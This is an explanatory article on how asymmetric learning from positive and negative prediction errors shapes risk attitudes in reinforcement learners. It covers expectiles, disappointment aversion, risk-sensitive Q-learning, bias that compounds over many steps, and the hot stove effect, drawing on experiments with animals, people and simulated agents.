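# How asymmetric learning from gains and penalties shapes the risk attitudes of trained agents

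## What is asymmetric learning?

Asymmetric learning is trial-and-error learning in which good and bad surprises of the same size change the learner's expectations by different amounts. For example, a learner might raise its estimate of a slot machine's value by 15 after a surprising win but lower it by only 5 after an equally surprising loss. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the idea to describe how people and animals learn from experience, and computer scientists sometimes build it into artificial learners deliberately. It is connected with risk because an option that always pays the same soon stops producing surprises, but a gamble keeps producing them, so the imbalance mainly affects the learner's estimates of gambles.

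The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of how agents, such as rats, people or computer programs, learn to act from rewards and penalties. A reward is a number that scores an outcome, and a penalty is a negative reward. In the standard scheme described in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026), the agent observes its situation, takes an action, and receives a reward along with a new situation. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each situation. Because actions can have consequences much later, the agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards that follow, usually with later rewards counting for less. A value is the agent's estimate of the reward that an option or situation will bring.

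### Learning from surprise

Slot machines make the simplest example, and researchers use them constantly. In the version that Wilson and Collins (2019) present in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a player makes 1,000 choices between two machines. One pays out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%, but the player does not know this and has to find out by playing. A natural method is to keep a running estimate for each machine and to correct it after every play:

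V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the player's estimate of the machine's value, and r is the reward the machine has just paid. The difference r − V is the prediction error, which is positive when the machine pays more than expected and negative when it pays less. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the prediction error that is added to the estimate. The estimate never changes if α is 0 and equals the latest payout if α is 1.

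The same rule can be written as (1 − α)V + αr, so the estimate is a weighted average of past payouts in which older payouts count less. At α = 0.2, the latest payout has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. No single learning rate suits every environment. In *A primer on the use of computational modelling to investigate affective states*, Neville, Mendl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a rat that visits a trough for sugar solution. A high learning rate keeps the rat's estimate accurate when the amount of solution changes quickly but systematically, but makes the estimate follow random variation when the average is steady and individual deliveries are erratic.

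Psychologists arrived at prediction errors through an experiment that simpler theories could not explain. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue alongside it. The rats learned nothing about the second cue, although the outcome followed it every time, because the outcome was no longer a surprise. The Rescorla-Wagner model expresses this idea mathematically, and the slot-machine rule above is its simplest form. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the model to sequences of events. In their version, the agent compares its old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the situation it has reached. Suppose a situation has a value of 40, the agent receives 10 on leaving it, and the next situation has a value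 of 50, which a discount of 0.9 reduces to 45. The prediction error is 10 + 45 − 40 = 15, a good surprise even though the reward was small. Neuroscientists later found dopamine neurons whose firing closely resembles such a signal.

### Two learning rates

Early models used a single learning rate for every prediction error, as *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* (2023) notes. Asymmetric learning replaces it with two:

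V ← V + α+(r − V) after a positive prediction error

V ← V + α−(r − V) after a negative prediction error

Nothing else changes. The rule has been in the research literature since the early 2000s and is now a standard baseline. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026), for example, tests newer accounts against it. The asymmetry level, τ = α+ / (α+ + α−), summarizes the two rates. It equals 0.5 when the rates are equal and exceeds 0.5 when good surprises have the larger effect.

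For example, suppose two learners estimate the average payout of a machine that pays 0 or 100 with equal chances. Both start at the true average of 50. One learner has a single rate of 0.2. The other has α+ = 0.3 and α− = 0.1, which average 0.2 but give an asymmetry level of 0.75. The machine then pays 100, 0, 100 and 0.

| Payout | Equal rates: prediction error | Equal rates: new value | Unequal rates: prediction error | Unequal rates: new value |
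|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +50 | 60 | +50 | 65 |
| 0 | −60 | 48 | −65 | 58.5 |
| 100 | +52 | 58.4 | +41.5 | 70.95 |
| 0 | −58.4 | 46.7 | −70.95 | 63.9 |

Both learners received the same two wins and two losses. The first finishes a little below 50 only because the last payout was a loss. If the machine pays 0, 100, 0 and 100 instead, it finishes at 53.3. The learner with unequal rates finishes above 50 in either order, at 63.9 or 68.7. Its estimate does not rise forever, because the higher it gets, the less each win exceeds it and the more each loss falls short of it. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves that the estimate settles in the long run on a kind of lopsided average.

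An estimate is optimistic if it is above the true average and pessimistic if it is below. Swapping the two rates in the example would make the learner pessimistic.

### Penalties and bad surprises

In asymmetric learning, the learning rate depends on the sign of the prediction error, not on whether the outcome is a gain or a penalty. A penalty can produce an error of either sign. A driver who expects a fine of 80 and receives one of 30 has a reward of −30 against an expectation of −80, so the prediction error is +50. With the rates used above, the driver applies the larger one, 0.3, and now expects a fine of 65. A fine of 130 would have produced an error of −50, and at the smaller rate, 0.1, the driver would now expect a fine of 85. Similarly, a bonus of 40 produces a negative error for a worker who expected 70.

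The difference appears when all outcomes lie on one side of zero. Suppose every outcome is a fine of either 20 or 100. An agent with one learning rate for gains and another for penalties would always use the penalty rate, so its estimate would be unbiased. An agent with separate rates for good and bad surprises would treat each light fine as a good surprise and each heavy one as a bad surprise. With α+ above α−, it would come to expect lighter fines than it gets on average.

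Published work often blurs the difference between learning that treats gains and losses differently and learning that treats positive and negative prediction errors differently. *Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning Explains Human Choice Patterns in Decision-making Under Risk* (Shahdoust, Cowan and colleagues, 2026) describes learning that "weights reward and loss differently", although the model it fits has separate rates for positive and negative prediction errors. The loose wording does no harm in this experiment, because its 47 participants played a card game in which each correct guess earned 50 cents and each wrong one cost 50 cents. Any expectation based on those two outcomes lies between them, so a win is always better than expected and a loss always worse. For the same reason, a game with only two outcomes cannot show which of the two rules a player follows. To find out, an experimenter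 needs an intermediate outcome that is better than expected in one setting and worse than expected in another.

### Unequal learning and unequal rewards

An agent can also treat good and bad outcomes unequally because its rewards are weighted before it learns from them. If a designer counts every loss double, a fair bet to win or lose 100 gives the agent +100 or −200, and an agent with a single learning rate learns to value the bet at about −50. An agent that receives the true amounts but learns with α+ = 0.1 and α− = 0.3 also ends up with an estimate around −50, because at that point a win raises the estimate by 15 and a loss lowers it by 15. Both agents turn down the bet, so an observer could not tell them apart from this choice alone.

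The two agents treat certain outcomes differently. The agent with doubled losses learns to value a certain loss of 40 at −80, so it prefers the bet. For the agent with two learning rates, a certain loss of 40 produces smaller and smaller prediction errors until the estimate reaches −40, whatever its learning rates, so it accepts the loss instead. An asymmetric reward can therefore distort the values of both certain and uncertain outcomes, while asymmetric learning, given enough experience, distorts only the uncertain ones. The agents also differ on the machine that pays 0 or 100. It never produces a loss, so doubling losses doesn't change its estimated value, but unequal learning rates do.

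Niv, Edlund and colleagues (2012) used this logic in *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain*. Sixteen people in a brain scanner chose among coloured slot machines whose payoffs they had to learn by playing. One machine always paid 20 cents and another paid 0 or 40 cents with equal chances, so the two had the same average. The researchers compared three models of the choices. The first had a single learning rate and took the money at face value. The second also had a single rate, but 40 cents could count for more or less than twice as much as 20 cents. If 40 cents felt like only 30, for instance, the risky machine would be worth 15 on average and a player would avoid it. The third took the money at face value, like the first, but had separate rates for positive and negative prediction errors. The experiment also included a machine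 that always paid 40 cents, so the researchers could check how much 40 cents was worth to each person without risk. These values did not fully explain the participants' sensitivity to risk, so the learning process itself may also have contributed. The evidence is only suggestive because the study had just sixteen participants.

### Beliefs and choices

An agent uses a policy to turn its value estimates into actions. In most of these models the policy is softmax choice, under which the agent picks option A over option B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_A − V_B))), where V_A and V_B are its estimates of the two options' values. The inverse temperature β sets how consistently the agent favours the option with the higher estimate. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing that option.

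A risk attitude is a pattern in such choices. Economists measure it by finding the sure amount that an agent considers exactly as good as a gamble, which is called the gamble's certainty equivalent. For example, a fair coin flip that pays 100 or nothing pays 50 on average. An agent whose certainty equivalent for this flip is 50 is risk-neutral. An agent with a certainty equivalent of 35 is risk-averse, because it would give up 15 on average to avoid the uncertainty. An agent with a certainty equivalent of 65 is risk-seeking.

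Optimism, by contrast, is a property of beliefs, and neither it nor risk attitude determines the other. An agent that overestimates two identical gambles by the same amount is optimistic about both, but its choices between them don't reveal that optimism. An agent can also know a gamble's average return precisely and still avoid it. Mahajan and Seymour describe artificial agents that maximise the expected return minus a measure of risk, such as a multiple of the return's variance. These agents are risk-averse by design, even when their beliefs are accurate.

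Experiments on animals and people show how easily an observer can mistake a greater weight on rewards for optimism. In a common test of mood, researchers teach rats to press a lever for sugar when they hear one tone and to hold back when they hear another to avoid an unpleasant noise. They then play a tone halfway between the two. Researchers have traditionally read a press as a sign of optimism. Neville and colleagues report a study in which rats were more inclined to press after receiving mildly unpleasant puffs of air. A model of their decisions indicated that these rats gave rewards more weight relative to punishments, so they need not have thought success was more likely. In a similar experiment, people in an unpleasant room leaned towards the pessimistic response but also weighted wins more heavily than losses. These effects pushed their choices in opposite directions, and a conventional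 analysis found no difference from people in a pleasant room.

In the simplest agents, though, choices depend only on learned values. If such an agent has learned the worth of sure amounts correctly, its certainty equivalent for a gamble is the value it has learned for that gamble. After the four plays in the table, the learner with unequal rates valued the machine at 63.9. If it chose between the machine and a sure 60 by softmax with β = 0.1, it would play the machine about 60% of the time, compared with about 21% for the learner with equal rates. Four plays prove little, since both estimates still swing with every payout, but they show how unequal learning rates could lead an agent to favor gambles.

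Evidence from people is consistent with that route but doesn't establish it. According to Mahajan and Seymour, the two-rate model best fit the data from the slot-machine experiment by Niv and colleagues, and the more risk-averse participants had higher learning rates for negative prediction errors. However, these learning rates are inferred from choices, and another mechanism can sometimes explain the same choices. Kwon and colleagues had a language model search for alternatives to the two-rate rule, using data from 386 people who learned which of three options paid best. It found a model that did better with a single learning rate, in which the value of an option fades while a person leaves it unchosen. The question is therefore whether the learning rule alone can produce optimism and a taste for risk in an agent that receives its rewards undistorted and favours whatever it values more.

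## What value does an asymmetric learner settle on?

An asymmetric learner's estimate stops drifting when its upward and downward updates balance on average. For the learner with α+ = 0.3 and α− = 0.1 and the machine that pays 0 or 100 with equal chances, they balance at 75, where a win raises the estimate by 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 and a loss lowers it by 0.1 × 75 = 7.5. Below 75, wins have the larger effect, and above it, losses do, so the learner settles around 75 although the machine pays 50 on average. With the two rates swapped, it settles around 25.

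### The balance point

The same reasoning works for any reward that varies at random. The learner rests at the value V for which

α+ × E[max(r − V, 0)] = α− × E[max(V − r, 0)]

where E stands for the average over all possible outcomes. The average on the left is the expected upward error, meaning how far outcomes exceed V when those below V count as zero. The average on the right is the expected downward error. Raising V shrinks the left side and enlarges the right, so only one value can balance them.

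Dividing both sides by α+ + α− replaces the two rates with τ and 1 − τ. The solution is the expectile at level τ, which the econometricians Newey and Powell introduced in 1987. The 0.5 expectile is the ordinary average. Suppose a machine pays 0, 50 or 100 with equal probability. Its 0.75 expectile is 70, because at that value the expected downward error, (20 + 70)/3 = 30, is three times the expected upward error, 30/3 = 10. Only the ratio of the rates matters, so a learner with rates of 0.03 and 0.01 settles on the same value as one with 0.3 and 0.1, but about ten times more slowly. Learners with different asymmetry levels settle on different values, so the values from a group of them carry information about the whole spread of outcomes.

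For a prize of 1 that the learner wins with probability p, the expected upward error is p(1 − V) and the expected downward error is (1 − p)V. Solving for V gives

V = α+p / (α+p + α−(1 − p))

The formula is easier to interpret in odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A learner values the prize as if the odds of winning were three times the true odds when α+ is three times α−, and a third of the true odds when α− is three times α+.

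| True chance of winning 1 | Value at τ = 0.25 | Value at τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.029 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.250 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 90% | 0.750 | 0.964 |
| 99% | 0.971 | 0.997 |

The optimistic learner's error, relative to the true average, is greatest for long shots. It values a 1% chance of the prize at almost three times its worth, but overvalues a 99% chance by less than 1%. The pessimistic learner similarly overweights rare failures. It values a 99% chance of the prize as if the chance of failure were nearly 3% rather than 1%.

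### From optimistic values to risky choices

An asymmetric learner values sure rewards correctly, but its bias on gambles grows with the spread of the outcomes. If a fair coin flip pays m + s or m − s, the learner settles on m + (2τ − 1)s. At τ = 0.75, the learner adds half of s to the true average.

Suppose an agent has three options with the same average reward of 50: a sure 50, a coin flip for 40 or 60, and a coin flip for 0 or 100. At τ = 0.75 it learns to value them at 50, 55 and 75. At τ = 0.25 it learns values of 50, 45 and 25. An agent that picks the option it values most therefore takes the widest gamble at τ = 0.75 and the sure 50 at τ = 0.25. The optimistic agent would even turn down a sure 70 for the widest gamble, because its certainty equivalent for that gamble is 75, and it would give up 20 on average each time.

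*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* lists several properties of expectiles that make the agent's risk attitude the same for small and large stakes, and for gains and losses. Adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the value, so a coin flip for 1,000 or 1,100 has a value of 1,075 at τ = 0.75, with the same bias of 25 as before. Multiplying every outcome by ten multiplies the bias by ten. At τ = 0.75, a coin flip to lose 100 or nothing has a value of −25, so the agent prefers it to a sure loss of 40. People often avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose, and a single pair of learning rates can't produce that combination.

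If one option gives at least as good a chance as another of reaching each level of reward, and a better chance of reaching some levels, its expectile is higher at any τ. This limits the damage the bias can do. An asymmetric learner may overvalue risky options, but once its values have settled, it will not rank an option above one that is better in this sense.

### Disappointment aversion

Economists already had a theory of choice that leads to the same values. Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, developed a model of preferences over lotteries with just one more parameter than expected utility theory, in which people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability. The extra parameter is β, which has nothing to do with the inverse temperature in softmax choice. In Gul's model, a person compares each outcome with the value of the gamble itself. Outcomes above that value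 bring elation and those below it bring disappointment. The gamble's value is the point at which

expected elation = (1 + β) × expected disappointment

A positive β makes a person disappointment-averse, and a negative β makes them seek elation. The learner's balance condition corresponds to 1 + β = α−/α+ if rewards count at face value. A learner with α− three times α+ has a β of 2, and one with α+ three times α− has a β of −2/3.

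*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* proves that asymmetric learning converges to this value with probability one, assuming that the rewards are bounded and drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The learning rates must also shrink over time while their ratio stays fixed. They must shrink slowly enough that their sum over time is infinite, so that the learner can recover from any starting value, and fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that the effect of random variation fades. Rates proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of plays, meet both conditions.

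A learner with unequal rates can therefore violate expected utility theory. Gul showed that disappointment aversion is consistent with the Allais paradox, a common pattern of choice that the theory rules out. In one version, people prefer a sure 30 to an 80% chance of 40, but prefer a 20% chance of 40 to a 25% chance of 30. The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four, so an expected-utility maximiser who took the sure 30 would also take the 25% chance of 30. A learner with τ = 0.25 switches as people do. It values the 80% chance of 40 at 22.9, so it takes the sure 30, but it values the 20% chance of 40 at 3.08 and the 25% chance of 30 at 3.00.

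*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* also interprets the pessimistic case as a game against an imaginary opponent called Nature, who tries to minimize the agent's average reward. Nature can multiply the odds of any one event by 1 + β, and the agent then takes the ordinary average under the altered probabilities. Nature's best move is always to pick the disappointing outcomes. In the coin flip for 0 or 100, with β = 2, Nature raises the odds of losing from 1:1 to 3:1. The chance of losing becomes 75% and the average falls to 25, the value that the pessimistic learner reaches. If the outcomes are 0, 50 and 100 with equal chances, Nature triples the odds of 0 and the average falls to 30. Tripling the odds of getting 0 or 50 would lower it only to 35.7, because 50 would become more likely too.

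Nothing in the learner represents disappointment or an opponent, but the game shows what pessimism protects against. If the probabilities change after the agent has finished learning, the new average cannot be lower than the pessimistic value as long as no outcome has become more than 1 + β times as likely relative to any other. For an optimistic learner, Nature is helpful instead, so the learned value is a ceiling on the average under similar changes.

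### Learning over many steps

In *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998) applied unequal learning rates to tasks that require a sequence of actions, as most artificial agents' tasks do. They modified Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent learns a value for each action in each situation and values the next situation by its best action. They multiplied positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ, where κ lies between −1 and 1. At κ = 0.5, negative errors are weighted three times as heavily as positive ones, so τ = 0.25.

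Neuneier and Mihatsch, who published a fuller treatment in 2002, found that for every κ strictly between −1 and 1 there is exactly one set of values on which learning can settle. Under the usual conditions, the modified Q-learning converges to these values with probability one if the agent keeps a separate table entry for every action in every situation. The guaranteed speed of convergence falls as κ approaches either extreme. At κ = 0.9 it is a tenth of what it is at κ = 0 with the same learning rate. As κ approaches 1, the agent's policy approaches the one whose worst possible outcome is best, however unlikely that outcome is.

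Neuneier and Mihatsch tested the method on an artificial stock market in which the price tended to rise, but a sudden crash became more likely as it got higher. At each step the agent chose between stock and cash, and it paid a fee for moving from cash into stock. At κ = 0.3 the agent became more cautious only when it held cash, but by κ = 0.8 it was also more cautious when it held stock. At κ = 0.9 it invested in only five of the possible situations, and at κ = 1 it never invested. They also ran 10,000 simulations from a starting point where a crash was likely, using κ values of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The higher values made losses less frequent without significantly changing the distribution of gains. This result is favourable, but it comes from a market the researchers designed themselves.

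The sign of a risk parameter often causes confusion. A positive κ makes Neuneier and Mihatsch's agent avoid risk. In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, by Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), a positive β makes the agent seek risk, which is the opposite of Gul's β. Their rule weights errors smoothly by size, so large errors have a more lopsided effect than small ones.

| Parameter | Effect of a positive value | Asymmetry level τ |
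|---|---|---|
| κ in Neuneier and Mihatsch | Avoids risk | (1 − κ)/2 |
| β in Gul | Avoids risk | 1/(2 + β) |
| β in Delétang and colleagues | Seeks risk | 1/(1 + exp(−βd)) for errors of size d |

### Bending the prediction error

On a graph, the effect of a prediction error under the two-rate rule is a straight line with a kink at zero. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this line with a utility function u, which can be any suitable rising curve:

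Q ← Q + α × u(prediction error)

In the simplest version, the agent settles on the value at which the average of u(prediction error) is zero, where u is the function that weights each error. If u is curved, the agent can seek risk in some gambles and avoid it in others, which isn't possible if u only multiplies positive errors by one constant and negative errors by another. Suppose a gamble pays +1 or −1, and u turns a positive error x into x²/2 and a negative error into −x². The agent then values a 10% chance of winning as if it were about 19%, and a 90% chance as if it were about 68%. People in gambling experiments also tend to overrate small chances and underrate large ones.

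Shen and colleagues proved that this kind of Q-learning converges if the learning rates shrink suitably, the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, and the slope of u stays between two positive limits. Simple power curves such as x² break the last condition, so they need adjusting at very small and very large errors.

To test the model on people, the researchers asked 30 healthy young adults to play stockbrokers. In each of 80 rounds, a participant made three investments of 0 to 3 euros, and the size of each investment determined which market came next. Investing 2 or 3 euros every time led through the markets with the highest average return, 90 per round, but also the greatest variation. Investing 0 or 1 euro every time led to an average loss of 9.75. In the last 60 rounds, 17 participants mainly followed the profitable path, six mainly followed the losing one, and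 seven had no clear preference.

The researchers fitted three models to these choices: ordinary Q-learning, a model that applied a utility curve to the reward, and one that applied it to the prediction error. They compared the models using a score that penalises extra parameters. Applying the curve to the reward improved the score by only 23 points over ordinary Q-learning, while applying it to the prediction error improved it by 500. This favours the view that the participants' risk attitudes came from how they learned rather than from distorted rewards. It is weaker evidence for two learning rates in particular, because none of the three models used the plain two-rate rule. Cautious participants also saw less of the profitable markets, so some may have avoided large investments because they never learned how well those paid.

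For most participants, the best-fitting curve flattened for large errors in both directions. Shen and colleagues took this as a sign that people avoid risk after good surprises and seek it after bad ones, in line with prospect theory, the leading psychological account of risky choice. But in their two-outcome example, a curve of this shape makes a learner underrate small chances of the better outcome and overrate large ones. People usually do the opposite with gains, so the match with prospect theory is only partial.

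The participants played in a brain scanner. The model's prediction errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives signals from dopamine neurons. The model's values correlated with activity in the striatum, the cingulate cortex and the insula, while the values from ordinary Q-learning did not correlate with activity anywhere, even at a lenient statistical threshold. These correlations make the model more plausible, but they don't show that the brain computes the same curve.

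### How the bias compounds

In a long task, a modest bias at each step can add up to a very large one. Suppose an agent makes ten independent bets, each equally likely to win or lose 1, and future rewards count in full. The agent's state records how many bets remain but not how much it has won. At τ = 0.75, it learns to value the last bet at 0.5. When two bets remain, it learns from the result of the next bet plus the 0.5 it expects from the last one. The fixed 0.5 carries over and the next bet adds another 0.5, so the value is 1. By the same logic, the agent values all ten bets at +5.

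The agent's total winnings average zero, and their 0.75 expectile is only about 1.4 because wins and losses in separate bets partly cancel. A learner that updates its starting value from the final total settles around 1.4. A step-by-step learner arrives at +5 because it applies its bias to every bet before any wins and losses can cancel. Recording the winnings in its state would not change this, since it would still apply the bias at each coin flip.

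In an example with two independent bets, the 0.75 expectile of their total is 0.67, but their separate values add up to 1. If both bets depended on the same coin flip, they would win or lose together, so neither could offset the other and the expectile of the total would also be 1. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* gives the general rule that an optimistic learner never values a sum at more than the sum of the separate values, and a pessimistic learner never values it at less.

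The gap widens as the task gets longer. The step-by-step bias grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the bias in the total grows roughly with the square root of that number. For 100 bets, the biases are +50 and about +4.4. Even an asymmetry level of 0.55, which adds 0.1 to the value of a single bet, adds 10 to the value of a hundred. Discounting limits the build-up but doesn't remove it. If the bets never end, a learner with τ = 0.75 values the sequence at +5 when the discount is 0.9, because 5 = 0.5 + 0.9 × 5, and at +50 when the discount is 0.99.

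Compounding can also reverse a decision. Suppose each of the ten bets wins 1.4 or loses 0.6, for an average gain of 0.4. A pessimistic step-by-step learner with τ = 0.25 values each bet at −0.1 and the whole sequence at −1, so it declines. If the same bets were combined into a single payout, a learner with the same τ would value them at about +2.6 and accept. The agent's risk attitude therefore depends on both its learning rates and how its designer divides the task into steps.

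Beggs (2021), in *Reference Points and Learning*, shows what the step-by-step learner is estimating. In a wide class of asymmetric rules, a certainty equivalent replaces the average value of what comes next at every step. Economists call the resulting preferences recursive and use them in models of saving and investment. Gul's disappointment aversion is a special case. According to Beggs, neither Mihatsch and Neuneier in 2002 nor Niv and colleagues in their brain-scanning study had interpreted the values that the two-rate rule reaches. On this account, +5 is the correct value of the ten bets for an agent with these preferences, although it is not the expectile of the agent's return.

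Some risk-sensitive rules avoid the discrepancy. When payoffs follow a normal distribution, Delétang and colleagues' rule settles on the average plus β/2 times the variance. The variances of independent bets add, so with no discounting the step-by-step value equals the value of the total. But doubling the size of the rewards quadruples the bias, so Delétang and colleagues advise choosing β by experiment. Their result is also exact only for normal distributions.

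### When the result is only approximate

The convergence proofs assume learning rates that shrink towards zero, but many models of people and animals, and many artificial agents, use constant rates. With constant rates, the learned value never stops moving. If a learner with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 plays for 0 or 100, its value ends up fluctuating around 75 with a standard deviation of about 13, so at any moment it may well value the machine below a sure 70. Cutting both rates to a tenth reduces the standard deviation to about 4, but the value then takes about 34 plays, instead of about three, to move halfway from 50 to 75 on average.

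When there are only two possible rewards, the higher one always produces a positive error and the lower one a negative error, and the long-run average of the fluctuating estimate is exactly the expectile. An intermediate reward, however, can be above the estimate when the estimate is low and below it when the estimate is high. This pushes the average slightly beyond the expectile, upwards for an optimistic learner and downwards for a pessimistic one. For the machine that pays 0, 50 or 100, with learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the average exceeds the expectile of 70 by well under one point.

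Neuneier and Mihatsch's guarantee also depends on how the agent stores its values. It covers tables with a separate entry for each action in each situation, along with a narrow class of problems in which the agent only decides when to stop. It does not extend to neural networks, where an update to one value also changes others, though the expectile may still be a useful guide to what such an agent learns.

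These results all assume that the learner keeps sampling every option. A pessimistic agent that can take a sure 50 soon stops playing a machine that pays 0 or 100, and its estimate of the machine's value then stops changing, possibly before it reaches 25. Even a learner with equal rates can end up avoiding a gamble this way.

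## Can a symmetric learner avoid or seek risk?

A learner with equal learning rates for gains and penalties can still come to avoid or prefer gambles. It may stop sampling a gamble that starts badly, learn from a distorted version of the reward, or use an algorithm that picks the highest or lowest of several noisy estimates. An observer who sees only its choices could easily mistake any of these for unequal learning rates.

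### The hot stove effect

Suppose an agent remembers only the last outcome of each option (a learning rate of 1) and always picks the option it values more. It can take a sure 0.5 or flip a coin for 0 or 1. If it starts with the coin and wins, it values the coin at 1 and flips again. The first loss lowers that value to 0, so the agent takes the sure 0.5 and never flips again. Half of these agents stop after one flip, and fewer than one in a thousand are still flipping after ten. Eventually they all take the safe option and undervalue the coin by 0.5.

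The error persists because the agent could correct it only by flipping the coin again, which it now avoids. An agent that overvalues the coin keeps flipping and soon discovers its mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They offered it as an alternative to the usual view that cautious people and organisations are cautious by nature. March had produced risk-averse learners in simulations five years earlier.

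The same agent can seek risk for a while if the bad outcome is rare. Suppose the gamble gives a reward of 0.6 nine times out of ten and a penalty of 0.4 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. After five plays, 59% of agents have not had the penalty and still prefer the gamble to a sure 0.5. After twenty plays, that share falls to 12%.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that sampling a gamble less after a bad start is enough to cause a bias, even if the learner never gives up on it completely. In one example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It draws ten more if the first two have a positive average but only one more if their average is negative, and then estimates the gamble's value by averaging all the payoffs. An early average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17, because ten new payoffs dilute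 it, while an early average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67. Across many learners, the final estimates average −0.14, and 59% of them are below zero. The bias also appears in learners that update with a single constant learning rate, and it fades as samples accumulate.

Ideal reasoning removes only part of the problem. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possible average payoff and revises them exactly as the evidence warrants. Denrell showed that such learners have no bias on average, even if they sample more after a good start. But when payoffs and starting beliefs follow normal distributions, most learners end up below their starting estimate, and a minority with larger overestimates balances them out.

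Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002), in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, found the same caution in simulated bees selected only for collecting nectar. Each bee made 100 flights over blue and yellow flowers, and bees that collected more were more likely to pass on the settings of their learning rule. The colour that gave more nectar changed partway through each bee's life, which favoured fast learning, and the successful populations evolved learning rates of about 0.8. The researchers then tested bees on flowers of one colour that always held 0.5 microlitres and flowers of the other that held 1 microlitre half the time. The bees consistently preferred the constant flowers. Bees whose ancestors had never met a variable flower did too, so an inherited dislike of variable flowers can't be the explanation.

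Real bumblebees had behaved similarly in an earlier experiment. They made about 85% of their visits to flowers that always held 2 microlitres, although the other flowers held 6 microlitres a third of the time.

The mathematical explanation is that low estimates last longer than high ones. If a bee's current estimate makes it choose the variable flower with probability p, it needs 1/p choices on average to get back to that flower and update the estimate. At p = 90% it is back after about 1.1 choices, but at p = 10% it takes ten. If a visit is equally likely to leave the bee in either condition, the bee makes about 5.6 choices per visit, so only 18% of its choices go to the variable flower. In general,

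share of choices that go to the gamble = 1 / E[1/p(V)]

where the average is over the values V that the agent holds after successive plays of the gamble. Niv, Joel and colleagues proved that this share is below one half at any learning rate above zero, and that it falls as the learning rate rises. Their proof assumes that the other option is certain and that 1/p curves upwards as a function of V, which is true of softmax choice. For a softmax agent with β = 5 that chooses between a sure 0.5 and a coin flip for 0 or 1, the share is 46% at a learning rate of 0.1 and 20% at 0.8. The speed of learning therefore matters here, whereas the expectile on which an asymmetric learner settles depends only on the ratio of its rates.

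### What weakens the hot stove effect

The effect disappears if the agent also sees the outcomes of options it did not choose. The agent that remembers only the last outcome would then learn what the coin paid after every flip, even when it hadn't bet. Its estimate would be 0 after half of the flips and 1 after the other half, so it would bet half the time. A bad outcome would not stop the agent from seeing later ones, so low estimates would not last longer than high ones.

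A higher α+ counteracts the effect without giving the agent any extra information. Consider a greedy agent that values the coin at 0.5 and wins its first flip. With equal rates of 0.2, its estimate rises to 0.6, and a single loss takes it back below 0.5. With α+ = 0.3 and α− = 0.1, its estimate rises to 0.65, and it takes three losses in a row to bring it back below 0.5. The agent still stops if it loses its first flip, and seven straight losses will make it stop however high its estimate was.

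Softmax agents never completely stop sampling, so their long-run behaviour is more informative. The table shows how often a softmax agent with β = 5 picks the coin over a sure payoff of 0.5, which it values correctly.

| α+ | α− | Picks the coin, seeing only its own outcomes | Picks the coin, seeing every flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 19% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 42% | 50% |
| 0.23 | 0.17 | 51% | 58% |
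| 0.3 | 0.1 | 74% | 76% |

Just after each flip, the agent with equal rates has an average estimate of 0.5, which is accurate. Averaged over all rounds, though, its estimate is about 0.42, because it waits longer to flip again when the estimate is low. Making α+ slightly larger than α− almost exactly cancels the resulting caution.

In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) studied ε-greedy, a common algorithm that usually picks the option with the best average so far and occasionally picks at random. They let the random picks become rarer over time without ever stopping. If a sure option and a gamble with symmetric payoffs have the same average payoff, the probability that this algorithm picks the sure option approaches one. Programmers can counteract this preference by favouring options that the agent has seldom tried.

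This happens even though the agent keeps sampling the gamble and its estimate becomes accurate. The agent plays the gamble almost every round when the gamble's total winnings are ahead of the sure option's, so the total changes quickly. When the total is behind, the agent rarely plays and the total hardly moves, so it stays behind most of the time. With enough experience, the agent does come to favor a gamble that is better on average, but this can take a long time. In a simulation with a sure 0 and a gamble that averaged 0.1, the algorithm still favored the sure option well into the run.

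Haupt and Narayanan restored neutrality by adding a bonus to each option's average payoff. The bonus is proportional to √(log t / N), where t is the number of rounds so far and N is the number of times the agent has picked that option. It makes the agent optimistic about unfamiliar options regardless of their past payoffs, but it doesn't make the agent learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. The researchers also tried dividing each payoff by the probability with which the agent had picked the option, a standard way to remove sampling bias from an estimate. This overcorrected, and the algorithm became risk-seeking in simulations.

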